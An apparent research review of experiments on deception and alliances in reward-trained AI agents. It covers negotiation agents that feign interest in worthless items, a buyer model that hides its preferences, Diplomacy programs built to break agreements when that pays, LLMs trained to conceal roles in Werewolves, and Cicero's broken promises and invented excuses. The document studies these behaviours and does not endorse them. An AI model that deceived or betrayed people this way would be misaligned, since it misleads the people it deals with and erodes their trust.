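This final deal has the highest possible combined score, so two honest partners trying to maximise their total would also have chosen it. If the opening demand helped the agent, it did so by making the second offer look generous. Without that demand, the person might have held out for one of the hats, leaving the agent with 5 points and the person with 8. But the person might equally have accepted the second offer if the agent had made it first, in which case the show of interest gained nothing.

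The agent never mentioned the books. It asked for "everything else", which a greedy negotiator might do whatever the items were worth. To distinguish feigned interest from greed, it would help to know whether the agent asked for worthless items more often when doing so improved its result, or more often than the imitation model did. Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of feigned interest, but give no rate and make no such comparison. The planning step gave every candidate message an expected score, which could have provided useful evidence. If the 10 candidates included a simple request for the hats, comparing its score with that of the message sent would show whether also demanding the books raised the expected score.

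But in another of the printed dialogues, the same version of the agent gave up worthless items immediately. The book was worth 6 points to the agent, the hat 4 and the three balls nothing. It offered the person all the balls in its first message, insisted on the book and the hat, and again scored 10.

It is also unclear how much of the tactic came from people. Lewis and colleagues describe the people in their dialogues as generally honest, but in *Emergent Deception from Semi-Cooperative Negotiations* (2023), a short report from a research hackathon, Elias, Liu and Wang say the data included many deceptive examples. Neither group gives a count, though one could be made because the dialogues are public.

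Even a few examples might have been enough. The planning agent chose among messages drafted by a network that had learned to write by imitating people, and the reward training started from that same network. Reward could easily make a rare human tactic common, but it would have had more trouble inventing one without any human precedent. Elias and colleagues also found cases of GPT-4 feigning interest in worthless items without any training on the game, which suggests that human text can supply the tactic by itself. (Researchers have since trained recent language models on the same task, as a later section describes.)

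The experiment shows that an agent rewarded for points can adopt a bargaining style that misleads people at least occasionally. It is reasonable to guess that this happened because the agent learnt to deceive, but the published results don't establish that.

### Selfish agents with nothing to say

Giving agents no human language is one way to rule out human influence. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues had pairs of agents divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. The agents started with random behaviour and learned only from reward. On each turn, one agent proposed a division, and its partner could accept it or propose another. The number of turns varied unpredictably between four and ten, because a fixed limit would have let one agent wait until the last turn and make a lopsided offer, leaving the other to accept it or get nothing.

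In one version, the agents couldn't see each other's proposals, only strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start and didn't bind the sender. If the partner accepted, the hidden proposal decided who got what. An agent would have done very well if it could make its symbols mean "half for you" while its hidden proposal took everything.

Selfish agents told no such lie, because they never gave the symbols a meaning. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol regardless of the items, and they claimed the whole pile in every hidden proposal. These pairs obtained 75% of the highest possible combined reward with symbols alone, about the same as the 77% they obtained with no communication. When they could also see each other's proposals, which were binding, they obtained 87%.

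Agents that received the sum of both rewards did develop a code, and pairs of them reached 99% with symbols alone. Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to work out from the messages how much each agent valued each item. It was right 81% of the time for the agent that moved second and 26% for the agent that moved first, compared with 20% by chance. The second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener. For selfish pairs, the figures were 21% and 25%, so their messages revealed almost nothing.

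This looks like the babbling equilibrium described earlier. It wasn't inevitable. Rough but honest messages can survive when agents' interests are close enough, and two agents that want different fruits and vegetables have much in common. Cao and colleagues suspect it arose partly because their agents had no memory of earlier games and so could not punish a partner whose proposal had contradicted its messages. The learning method may also have been too weak to find a workable code. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of the field, mentions similar failures in a 2019 study of self-interested agents in other games.

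Selfish agents could still take advantage of generous ones. In a further experiment, one agent trained with a community of ten, some selfish and some generous, meaning they were rewarded for the combined result. Against the generous members, a selfish agent using only symbols got at least 97% of the most it could have won. When proposals were visible and five members were generous, name tags identifying each partner raised the result for a selfish agent that moved first from 82% to 100% of that maximum. It had no need to mislead these partners, because they were willing to give everything away.

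The comparison with Lewis and colleagues suggests that human data may matter at least as much for making deception possible as for supplying deceptive tactics. Their agents learned English from human examples and had partners who assumed that words meant something. Agents that learn only from selfish reward may never develop the shared language that lying requires.

### A buyer that hides its preferences

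Agents can deceive each other without language if their actions are informative. *Emergent deception and skepticism via theory of mind* (Schulz, Alon and colleagues, 2023) studies a buyer and a seller who each reason about how the other thinks. The longer journal version is *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023).

The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it, gaining the value it places on that fruit minus the distance walked. The seller sees the choice and the distances, but not the buyer's preferences, and then sets prices for a second apple and a second orange. The buyer must buy one. For simplicity, the buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

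Suppose the apple is 2 steps away and worth 1 point to the buyer, while the orange is 8 steps away and worth 9. (These figures leave out the randomness that Alon and colleagues add to the buyer's choices.) A naive buyer takes the orange and gains 1 point. The seller infers from the 8-step walk that the buyer values an orange at 8 points or more, and charges just under 8. The buyer pays and gains about 1 more point, for a total of about 2.

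A buyer that foresees this takes the apple instead and loses 1 point. The seller then wrongly infers that the apple is worth more than 2 points to the buyer and that the orange is worth less than 8. Given only that information, the seller's best price for the orange is 4.5. The buyer gains 4.5 points from buying the orange and ends up with 3.5 in total.

The buyer's behaviour satisfies even the stricter definition of deception, which requires intention. It would have walked to the orange if the prices had been fixed in advance, and took the apple only because of what the seller would infer and then do. The buyer simulates the seller's reasoning and picks the action that will mislead it, whereas a poker program trained by regret minimisation can bluff without representing anyone's beliefs.

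Alon and colleagues then gave the seller a model of this scheming buyer. When one fruit was very close, the scheming buyer took it whatever its preferences, so the seller ignored that choice when inferring what the buyer preferred. The seller still learned a lot when the buyer chose the more distant fruit. An even more sophisticated buyer, which modelled this sceptical seller, had few further ways to deceive it.

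The agents received no reward for concealment itself. The deception and the scepticism follow from self-interest combined with a model of the other side. In some earlier work, according to Alon and colleagues, researchers had explicitly rewarded competing agents for hiding their intentions. Alon and colleagues stress that modelling others leads to deception only when the two sides' interests also conflict.

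But the researchers built that model into each agent, and each agent used it to calculate its best plan instead of discovering the plan by trial and error. *AI Deception* loosely describes the experiment as a case in which an AI "learned to deceive". The study is closer to a game theory calculation than to the training of Pluribus. It shows that a capable, self-interested planner would deceive in this game, but not how easily an ordinary learning agent would learn to.

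Scepticism can also mislead the seller in this experiment. It always assumes that the buyer is exactly one level less sophisticated than itself, so it can mistake a naive buyer for a schemer. In related simulations, *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024) found that overly cautious agents came to believe that an honest partner was trying to trick them, and earned less money or fewer points than they could have.

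## Training experiments with alliances and agreements

Most of the agents described so far faced one partner at a time. With three or more players, two can gain by helping each other at the expense of the rest. According to game theory, they can have reasons both to form such an alliance and to leave it. Agents trained only on their own reward may not find an alliance, however, because they can't benefit from an arrangement they never try. In most of the experiments below, the agents found one only after researchers added something else, such as an enforceable contract or a share in one another's rewards.

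### Why selfish learners fail to ally

Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, explain the difficulty with some very small games. In one of them, called Matching, three players each pick red or blue. If two match and the third doesn't, the pair splits a prize of 1. If all three match, each gets a third. Suppose Cara always picks red. Ann and Ben then face these results:

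| | Ben picks blue | Ben picks red |
|---|---|---|
| Ann picks blue | Ann 1/2, Ben 1/2, Cara 0 | Ann 0, Ben 1/2, Cara 1/2 |
| Ann picks red | Ann 1/2, Ben 0, Cara 1/2 | 1/3 each |

Ann and Ben would both gain by switching from red to blue together, leaving Cara with nothing. But if Ben picks blue with probability *q*, Ann earns an average of *q*/2 by picking blue and *q*/2 + (1 − *q*)/3 by picking red. Red is therefore better for her unless Ben is certain to pick blue, in which case both choices are equally good.

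This is an alliance dilemma. The players' total winnings are fixed, but two players would both gain by cooperating if everyone else's behaviour stayed the same, and each has a reason not to cooperate. In Matching, the reason is fear of being left alone. In a companion game called Odd One Out, it is greed, because a player who picks a colour that nobody else picks wins the whole prize.

An ordinary reinforcement learner treats the other players as part of the environment. Early in training, Ben picks roughly at random, so Ann earns an average of 1/4 from blue and 5/12 from red. She therefore picks blue less often, which makes blue even worse for Ben. Hughes and colleagues found that standard learning methods fail to form alliances in such games.

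They also built a slightly richer game as a toy model of economic competition. Each player starts with a pile of chips in their own colour. On each turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or throw it away, and whoever has the most chips at the end wins. Ann and Ben can beat Cara by giving chips to each other. But a chip Ann gives Ben helps only him, so she is safer throwing it away whatever he does.

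Hughes and colleagues found that reinforcement learners could discover alliances and stick to them once they could make contracts. Before moving, each player could name a partner, the move it promised and the move it wanted in return. If two players' offers matched, the game carried out both promises.

A contract makes an alliance easier for agents to discover as well as safer to join. Without one, Ann and Ben might happen to give each other a chip at the same time, but Ann gains nothing from her own gift, so nothing encourages her to repeat it. With a contract, she receives a chip for every one she gives, so she can learn the benefit by trial and error. But automatic enforcement also rules out betrayal, so this version can't show whether the agents would have kept their word. Another version replaced automatic enforcement with punishment for breaking a contract.

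In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) made alliances secure in a different way. Their agents proposed coalitions and ways of sharing the winnings. The first accepted proposal ended the game and left outsiders with nothing, so nobody could then lure a member away with a better offer, as Cara could in the majority-vote game.

### Teams that grew out of shared rewards

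Alliances can also form without contracts. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained agents at OpenAI that sometimes shared rewards. Each training game began by dividing the agents into random groups and setting random amounts of reward sharing within each group. Agent *i* received the sum, over all agents *j*, of *T*ᵢⱼ × *r*ⱼ, where *r*ⱼ is what agent *j* earned and *T*ᵢⱼ is *i*'s share of it. Each agent's shares add up to 1, so one agent might get 70% of its own reward plus 30% of a neighbour's.

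The agents saw these shares only with random noise added. The amount of noise varied by agent, so one agent in a pair might know that the two were friends while the other had to infer it from its partner's behavior. Baker expected this to make agents watch how others behaved and respond in kind. For the tests, Baker removed the sharing and the noise, and the agents played the original selfish game.

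One test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 2 points, and if both defected, neither earned any. If only one defected, it earned 4 and the other lost 2. Agents trained on purely selfish reward learned to defect every time. Agents trained with random sharing learned to cooperate with each other, but defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. The unequal information mattered, because agents that both received the same blurred figures learned to defect every time.

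When three agents took turns playing in pairs, the trained agents also developed something like a sense of reputation. Baker kept one agent out until the last round, then paired it with a program it had watched but never played. The agent defected more often if the program had always defected than if it had always cooperated.

A five-player game called Prisoner's Buddy tested alliances more directly. In each round, an agent picks another agent or sits out. Two agents that pick each other earn 2 points each. An agent whose pick is not returned loses 2 points, and the agent it picked gains 1. Suppose Alice and Bob have been a pair, and Eve tempts Alice away. If Bob still picks Alice, she earns 2 points with Eve and 1 from Bob's unreturned pick, so she gains by betraying him, at least until he stops picking her.

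Selfish learners formed no pairs and scored nothing. The agents trained with random sharing formed pairs that often lasted almost the whole game, even though each was now playing only for itself. The rules helped somewhat by allowing them four steps between scoring rounds to pick each other without penalty.

Baker's last test, Oasis, put three agents in a simulated physical world with enough food for two. The agents earned reward for staying alive and could attack each other. Among the selfish agents, deaths were spread fairly evenly. After training with sharing and high uncertainty, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game, which suggests that the other two had worked together to keep it from the food. Agents that Baker trained in fixed teams did better still, so the alliances were not perfect. The results also show that an alliance can be very bad for whoever is left out,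 even when it comes from training designed to encourage cooperation.

The alliances were spontaneous in the sense that nobody told the agents to form teams, and during the tests they had no stake in each other's rewards. But in the games they trained on, a partner's success often raised an agent's own reward, and Baker sorted the agents into random groups partly because this seemed likely to help them split into coalitions. The agents also stopped learning once rewards were no longer shared, so the experiment doesn't show how long their alliances would have lasted if training had continued with selfish rewards.

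More recent work does not use shared rewards, although it involves only two players. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs with randomly chosen strategies. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it and adapt during the game. They learned to cooperate, but when the researchers identified the opponent in advance or removed the simple programs, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

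Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to mutual extortion. An agent that adapts to its opponent can be extorted, because the opponent can behave in a way that makes cooperating the agent's best response and then take more than a fair share. New agents trained against an adaptable agent learned to do this. When the researchers set two of these extortionists against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more. As in Baker's experiments, not knowing who the other player was seems to have been essential.

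### Agreements between Diplomacy programs

In most of the experiments above, the agents either had contracts they couldn't break or made no explicit promises. In Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of conquest, players make many promises, but the rules don't enforce them. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles et al., 2022) uses the game to study what happens when some agents can break agreements and others can respond.

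Kramár and colleagues started with DeepMind programs that already played the silent version of the game, in which players can't communicate. These programs had first learned to imitate human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. Each had one neural network that suggested plausible moves and another that estimated every player's chance of winning from a given position. The researchers froze both networks and added two kinds of negotiating procedure.

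In the simpler form, two agents could only agree to peace for the coming turn, meaning that neither would move into the other's territory or help anyone else do so. An agent simulated the next turn several times with the agreement and several times without it. It proposed peace if its estimated chance of winning was higher with the agreement, and the deal took effect if both sides proposed it.

In the other form, an agreement specified every move that both sides would make next turn. Each agent could propose one such plan to each of the other six. It then chose one plan from those it had proposed or received, and a deal required both sides to choose the same one. An agent could also say it would accept either of the two plans between itself and a given partner. Since the agents were competing for partners, a plan that favoured its proposer too heavily would probably fail.

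To rank the plans, the agents used the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises

(*d*₁ − *d*₁⁰) × (*d*₂ − *d*₂⁰)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two sides' estimated chances of winning with the deal, and *d*₁⁰ and *d*₂⁰ are their chances without it. For example, suppose that without a deal the two sides would win 10% and 20% of the time. A plan that raised these chances to 16% and 22% would score 6 × 2 = 12. One that raised them to 14% and 24% would score 4 × 4 = 16, so the agents would prefer it. The estimates for "without a deal" also allowed for bargains that each side might strike with somebody else. There are far too many possible plans to check them all, so the agents sampled moves that looked promising and simulated the results.

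At first, the agreements were binding. Agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not when they agreed on exact moves, and up to 1.56 times as often when they could only agree to peace. Both groups used the same networks to choose moves, so the advantage came from coordination.

### When some agents break their agreements

Kramár and colleagues then wrote agents that could break their agreements. A "Simple Deviator" negotiated like the others and then chose its move as if it had agreed to nothing. A "Conditional Deviator" assumed that its partner would keep the agreement, simulated both keeping and breaking its own side, and chose whichever looked better. Against agents that always kept their agreements, Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often.

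A Conditional Deviator negotiated exactly as an honest agent would and decided only afterwards whether to keep the agreement. It didn't necessarily lie, because it had no plan to break the promise when it made it. But its partners regularly acted on a false expectation, and it profited because they did. That fits the definition of deception used here, so an agent can deceive through promises without planning to break them.

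Two kinds of defensive agent responded to this. Both behaved honestly until another player broke an agreement with them. "Binary Negotiators" then refused to make agreements with the offender for the rest of the game. "Sanctioning Agents" tried to make the offender lose by choosing moves that maximised *V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ, where *V*ᵢ is their own chance of winning and *V*ⱼ is the offender's, rather than *V*ᵢ alone.

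Shunning greatly reduced the advantage of breaking agreements, but deviators could still have an advantage when few players shunned them. Punishment worked better, and deviators won much less often than Sanctioning Agents when the Sanctioning Agents outnumbered them. Among honest players, the defensive agents did as well as ordinary negotiators because they behaved the same way.

The deviators in these games broke agreements for even a slight gain, so they provoked retaliation early. Kramár and colleagues therefore developed a "Learned Deviator", which kept its agreements until the immediate gain from breaking one rose above a set threshold and the ability of others to retaliate fell below a second. After that, it behaved like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tested many pairs of thresholds to find the one that won most often, playing more than 40,000 games with each pair against six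 Sanctioning Agents.

The best version broke very few agreements:

| | Peace agreements | Agreements on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Extra wins compared with Sanctioning Agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Wins in games with a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The percentage of agreements kept makes the agent sound more trustworthy than it was. An agent that made one agreement per turn and broke only the hundredth would have kept 99%, yet that one betrayal might decide the game. The Learned Deviator betrayed its partners in only a few games, but it chose moments when they could do little about it. It won more than half of those games, while an average player would win one in seven. Some of that success must come from its already strong position, since retaliation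 was less of a deterrent when the others were weak.

The researchers wrote the agent's code for breaking agreements, chose which two features of the position should matter and searched for the best thresholds. The agent therefore didn't discover betrayal itself and couldn't develop a different kind. The search found that, against opponents who punish betrayal, breaking an agreement rarely helps the agent until late in the game. Human Diplomacy players sometimes follow a similar strategy, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that the design of the game may explain why.

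The designers also built in the punishers' behaviour, and it may not last if agents are free to change it. Punishing an offender reduces an agent's own chance of winning, so a Sanctioning Agent could do better by leaving the punishment to others. Kramár and colleagues examined these incentives and found that a population of punishers was only close to stable. DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, a summary for general readers, warns that cooperation could gradually erode and suggests that playing the same opponents repeatedly, or tracking reputations, might help.

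### Recent training with larger groups

Agents trained on a game about alliances don't necessarily learn to form them. Sharan and Adak (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, trained agents on a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed around temporary alliances and inevitable betrayal. Players add coloured chips to piles, capture piles and often choose who moves next, so they can do one another favours. After 10,000 training games, the agents had learned most of the rules but still made occasional illegal moves, and they struggled with coalitions.

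This is weak evidence that reward can't produce alliances. Sharan and Adak left out the original game's free negotiation. They describe rewarding agents for legal moves, with smaller rewards later in the game, so an agent could collect rewards without ever helping an ally. All four players also learned through one network, which may have made it harder for distinct partnerships to develop.

A much larger effort with language models produced effective teamwork. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used games such as Werewolves, in which four to six players secretly belong to a majority team or a hidden team. The majority tries to identify the hidden players through discussion and votes. The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. They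 then trained it with reinforcement learning based on whether it won or lost, with a small penalty for unreadable moves.

In the three games used in training, the model's win rate against a larger Google model, Gemma-3-27B, rose from 33% to 57% after imitation and then to 81% after reward training. When it was on the majority side, the share of its votes that went to a hidden player rose from 41% to 63% and then to 82%. He and colleagues also found that the trained models shared information more openly, checked claims against public evidence and coordinated their votes.

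The hidden team has to deceive to win, so its results show how well reward taught deception. These are the win rates across six games, including three that the model had not trained on:

| Side and opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority, against an unfamiliar model | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
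| Hidden, against Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden, against an unfamiliar model | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reward training made the model better at finding hidden players regardless of its opponent, but better at staying hidden only against Gemma, its opponent during training. Much of what it learned about concealment may therefore have been specific to Gemma's weaknesses.

The improvement on unfamiliar games was also unreliable. In a repeat of the main training run, the win rate on those games rose to 51% and then fell to 38%, slightly below the level after imitation alone. He and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Zhang and others, which found that models do not reliably learn to play hidden-role games from rewards for winning and losing. The rules of these games also assign everyone to a team, so the models learned to work with allies but never had to choose them or decide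 whether to leave them.

### What alliances needed

Repeated play is a common explanation for cooperation among selfish players. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language model agents, states that in theory players must be able to see enough of each other's past behaviour and must be likely to play again. Baker's selfish agents met both conditions in Prisoner's Buddy but formed no pairs. Repeated play can make an alliance worth keeping without leading agents to discover it during training.

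Each experiment added something different to help agents cooperate. Contracts let Hughes and colleagues' agents gain from an exchange without the risk of giving something and getting nothing back. Baker's agents shared rewards during training, which gave them a reason to help each other, and because they were uncertain who was a friend, they learned to be selective. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained needed only a varied set of opponents, but nobody has shown in these experiments that the same method produces alliances among three or more players.

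Punishment, by contrast, protected agreements that agents could already make. Kramár and colleagues had to program it, whereas Baker's agents learned to retaliate on their own. Neither kind of punishment required the agents to value honesty. The Learned Deviator kept its agreements because it would usually have lost too much by breaking them, and it stopped keeping them when it had less to lose.

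These experiments therefore give little support to the idea that selfish reward is enough to produce alliances in agents that start with no knowledge of other players. Language models differ because they have already been trained on a lot of text about allies and traitors before they play.

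## Game records: did Cicero deceive its allies in Diplomacy?

The Diplomacy agents that Kramár and colleagues built could exchange only formal agreements about moves. Cicero, which Meta announced in 2022, negotiated in ordinary English with people who did not know they were playing against a program. Its developers included Noam Brown, who had co-created Pluribus, and Mike Lewis, who had led the experiment with the books, hats and balls. The developers described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. Park and colleagues examined records of its games and concluded in *AI Deception* that it was "an expert liar".

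Knowing how Cicero chose its words helps in judging between these descriptions, because the same broken promise could come from a plan to deceive, a later change of plan, or a message that wasn't based on any plan.

### Why Diplomacy players need allies

*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules Cicero played under. Seven players each control a great power in early twentieth-century Europe. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player who holds 18 centres wins outright. If nobody had won after eight game years, each with two rounds of moves, Cicero's games ended and the players shared the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres each held.

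Before each round of moves, the players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. The side with more support wins a contested region, and a tie usually leaves everyone where they were.

Suppose an English fleet holds the North Sea and a German fleet attacks it. Without support, the attack fails. If a French fleet supports Germany, the attack succeeds. If the French fleet supports England instead, England keeps the North Sea even if a second German unit joins the attack. France can promise its support to both sides, and the rules don't require it to keep either promise.

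### A planner and a language model

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero as a program with two main parts. One was a planner, which predicted what every other player would do that turn, then looked for Cicero's best orders in reply. To predict a player's moves, it started from a network that had learned how people tend to move after a given conversation, then shifted the prediction towards moves that would benefit that player. Cicero therefore didn't simply predict that players would do what they said.

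The other part was a language model trained on internet text and nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. For each message, it received the conversation so far, the position on the board and an "intent", which contained the orders Cicero currently planned to give and the most useful orders Cicero could plausibly expect from the recipient. For example, if Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the language model might write a request for that support.

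Cicero had every possible source of uninstructed deception: a reward for winning, human examples, general training on text, and rules that make betrayal useful. But the reward shaped only the planner. Cicero learned the value of different positions by playing against copies of itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. The copies did not talk during this training because simulating their conversations would have taken too much computation. The language model learned only to imitate people and received no reward for writing messages that won games, whereas reward had directly shaped the messages of some of the item-dividing agents.

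Cicero entered an online league in which players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Over 40 games, it averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents.

### How Meta tried to keep Cicero honest

People lie in Diplomacy, so a model trained on their messages and actual moves might learn to promise support while planning an attack. Cicero's developers tried to prevent this by labelling each training message with the moves it implied, rather than the moves the player went on to make.

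Cicero's developers trained another network to infer from a conversation what the players would do if they meant what they said. They left out of its training data the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, judging by how likely somebody was to begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The network then labelled the messages in the human games. If a player had promised support and then attacked, the label would ideally still be "support", so the language model would learn to promise support when Cicero planned to give it.

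During play, the language model received the orders that Cicero actually planned at that moment. The team accepted that this might warn people of an attack. In a test on unfiltered messages from 126 positions picked as interesting, experts judged 93% of the messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% when the language model couldn't see the plan.

A filter then rejected drafts that made Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. Brown and colleagues calibrated it on 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero, 20 of which contradicted the plan. It rejected 13 of the 20 and 24% of the others. At those rates, nearly 1% of the messages that got through would still have contradicted the plan, and the share may have been higher in tense positions. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero occasionally sent such messages.

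Another filter helped Cicero keep secrets. It compared eight drafts, estimating how each would affect the recipient's moves and Cicero's resulting expected score. If the difference between the best and worst was large enough, which happened about 15% of the time, it threw out the worst three. A draft that revealed a planned attack would tend to score badly. This filter probably led Cicero to withhold information more than to lie, but it selected messages for their effect on the recipient.

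In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion on the team, says that Cicero tended not to volunteer information but usually answered direct questions honestly. He also says that it played better when it didn't lie and that it had learned this, as the best human players do. But its designers had trained it to match its words to its plans, so its honesty was hardly spontaneous. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Adam Lerer, another member of the team, as saying that they abandoned deception partly because Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would hurt it later.

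### How a true message becomes false

Lewis wrote that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that its messages matched its plans at the time, though it sometimes changed those plans later. The team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, gave the same explanation in a question-and-answer session, where Goff added that Cicero had only ever "lied" by accident.

Cicero worked out a new plan every time it sent or received a message, about 18 times per negotiation period in an average game, and submitted its latest plan at the end of the turn. If it told England that it would keep its fleet in port and then received a good offer from Germany, it might send the fleet to attack England instead. Its design did not require it to tell England that the plan had changed.

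The planner did take past conversations into account, but only slightly. It chose the action *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + 0.003 × ln *τ*(*a*)

where *u*(*a*) is Cicero's expected share of the points and *τ*(*a*) is the estimated probability that a person would choose that action after the same conversations. Suppose a person who had promised to stay in port would be ten times as likely to stay as to attack. Attacking then carries a penalty of 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007. Cicero would therefore break its promise if doing so raised its expected share by more than 0.7 percentage points, when an average player gets about 14% of the points.

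According to Brown and colleagues, this small penalty made Cicero prefer moves consistent with its messages when its options were about equally good. Cicero generally gave conversations more weight when predicting other players' moves than when choosing its own, so it expected more consistency from them than from itself. In this respect, it resembled a milder version of Kramár and colleagues' Conditional Deviator, which negotiated like an honest agent and then broke agreements when that looked profitable.

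Cicero's promises about later turns were even less connected to its plans. It could agree to a long alliance without any long-term plan to keep it, because its planner chose orders only for the current turn. The language model's information about later turns came from a network that imitated human players. Cicero also didn't model how its messages would affect its relationships over the rest of the game.

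### The transcripts that Park and colleagues found

Park and colleagues report "numerous examples" of deception, but they don't say how many they found or how many promises Cicero kept. The cases they print show that Cicero could deceive other players, but not how often it did.

The most serious case comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Finally, it told Germany that they were ready to attack, and that England thought it had France's support. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it had planned the attack before it made the promise.

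That would be strong evidence of deception by a human player. It is weaker evidence for a program that made a new plan after every message, because talking to England could have shifted the plan towards defence, and talking to Germany could have shifted it back. The promise may also have contradicted the plan at the time without the filter catching it. Bakhtin and colleagues say that hostile plans sometimes put the language model in unfamiliar situations, since people rarely tell their victim honestly that they are about to attack.

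Cicero's plans consisted of orders for units, so they could not include an intention to make England believe something false. The closest thing to such an intention was the filter that favoured messages with profitable effects. It could well have scored a reassuring promise highly, because the promise might have led England to leave itself exposed. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the writer Gwern's warning that honest components can form a deceptive system, and this exchange may be an example. Cicero misled England, but the transcript doesn't establish that it planned to. To settle that, researchers would need a record of the plan behind each message.

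In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, but soon afterwards proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. A change of plan could easily explain this.

The same explanation may also apply to another case, in which Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite an earlier non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to make some easy gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. The planner may have predicted this, but the language model received only the planned orders, not the reasons for them, so it probably wrote the kind of excuse that people give after a betrayal. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that not giving the language model these reasons limited Cicero's ability to explain its actions.

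The last case began when a fault in Meta's infrastructure took Cicero offline for ten minutes. A player asked where it had been, and Cicero wrote that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this reply may have helped Cicero by making the player trust it as a fellow human. In an appendix, they go further and say that its goal was to build trust and win the game.

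This is much better explained as text with no plan behind it, because an intent contained only moves on the board and couldn't have called for mentioning a girlfriend. Brown and colleagues had already noticed that the language model tended to invent details about a personal life, which it did because human players often chat about theirs. They blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce such inventions, but this one got through. The player's more important false belief was that Cicero was a person, and the researchers caused it by choosing not to reveal which player was the program.

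### Counting broken promises

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 new games to measure how often Cicero broke its word. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. The researchers told the human players in advance that they would be playing with a program. The games produced 27,665 messages.

The researchers trained a parser to turn each message into a structured description of the moves it mentioned. A message counted as a broken commitment if the sender said it would make a move but left that move out of its final orders. For example, Germany would break a commitment if it agreed to move into Sweden but attacked Norway instead.

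| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to another Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.22% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.54% |

Cicero broke its word at a lower rate than people did, but the rates are shares of all messages, including small talk, and Cicero sent about twice as many messages per player. Extra small talk lowers the rate without making the sender more honest. Comparing the number of broken commitments may be fairer, since the same pairs of players were talking in both directions. Cicero broke 53 and people broke 63, a much smaller difference than the one between the rates.

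The detector also made many errors. Experts checked a sample of 4,792 messages, of which the detector had flagged 39. Only 20 of these flags were correct, a precision of 0.51. The detector missed 8 real cases, so it found 20 of 28, a recall of 0.71.

If the detector was equally accurate for everyone, all the true rates would be about 28% lower. Cicero's rate towards people would fall to about 0.55%, still below the human rates by the same proportion. But Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report the accuracy separately for Cicero and for people. If 65% of the flags on Cicero's messages were correct and only 40% of those on people's messages to Cicero, those two rates would be equal. With only 39 flags in the sample, this is hard to rule out.

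Some false alarms came from misread conditions. In one exchange, a player said it would retreat from Serbia if an attack dislodged its unit there, and the parser recorded a promise to move into Serbia. The detector also checked only specific moves and looked back only one message, so it missed a case in which a person deceptively accepted an alliance in warm terms. It would tend to miss deceptions like the false alliance and the conditional promise to defend England that are central to Park and colleagues' case, so its low count for Cicero doesn't refute that case.

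Later work has looked for deception in offers as well as promises. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's estimates of how good a move or position is to flag proposals that seem too good to be true.

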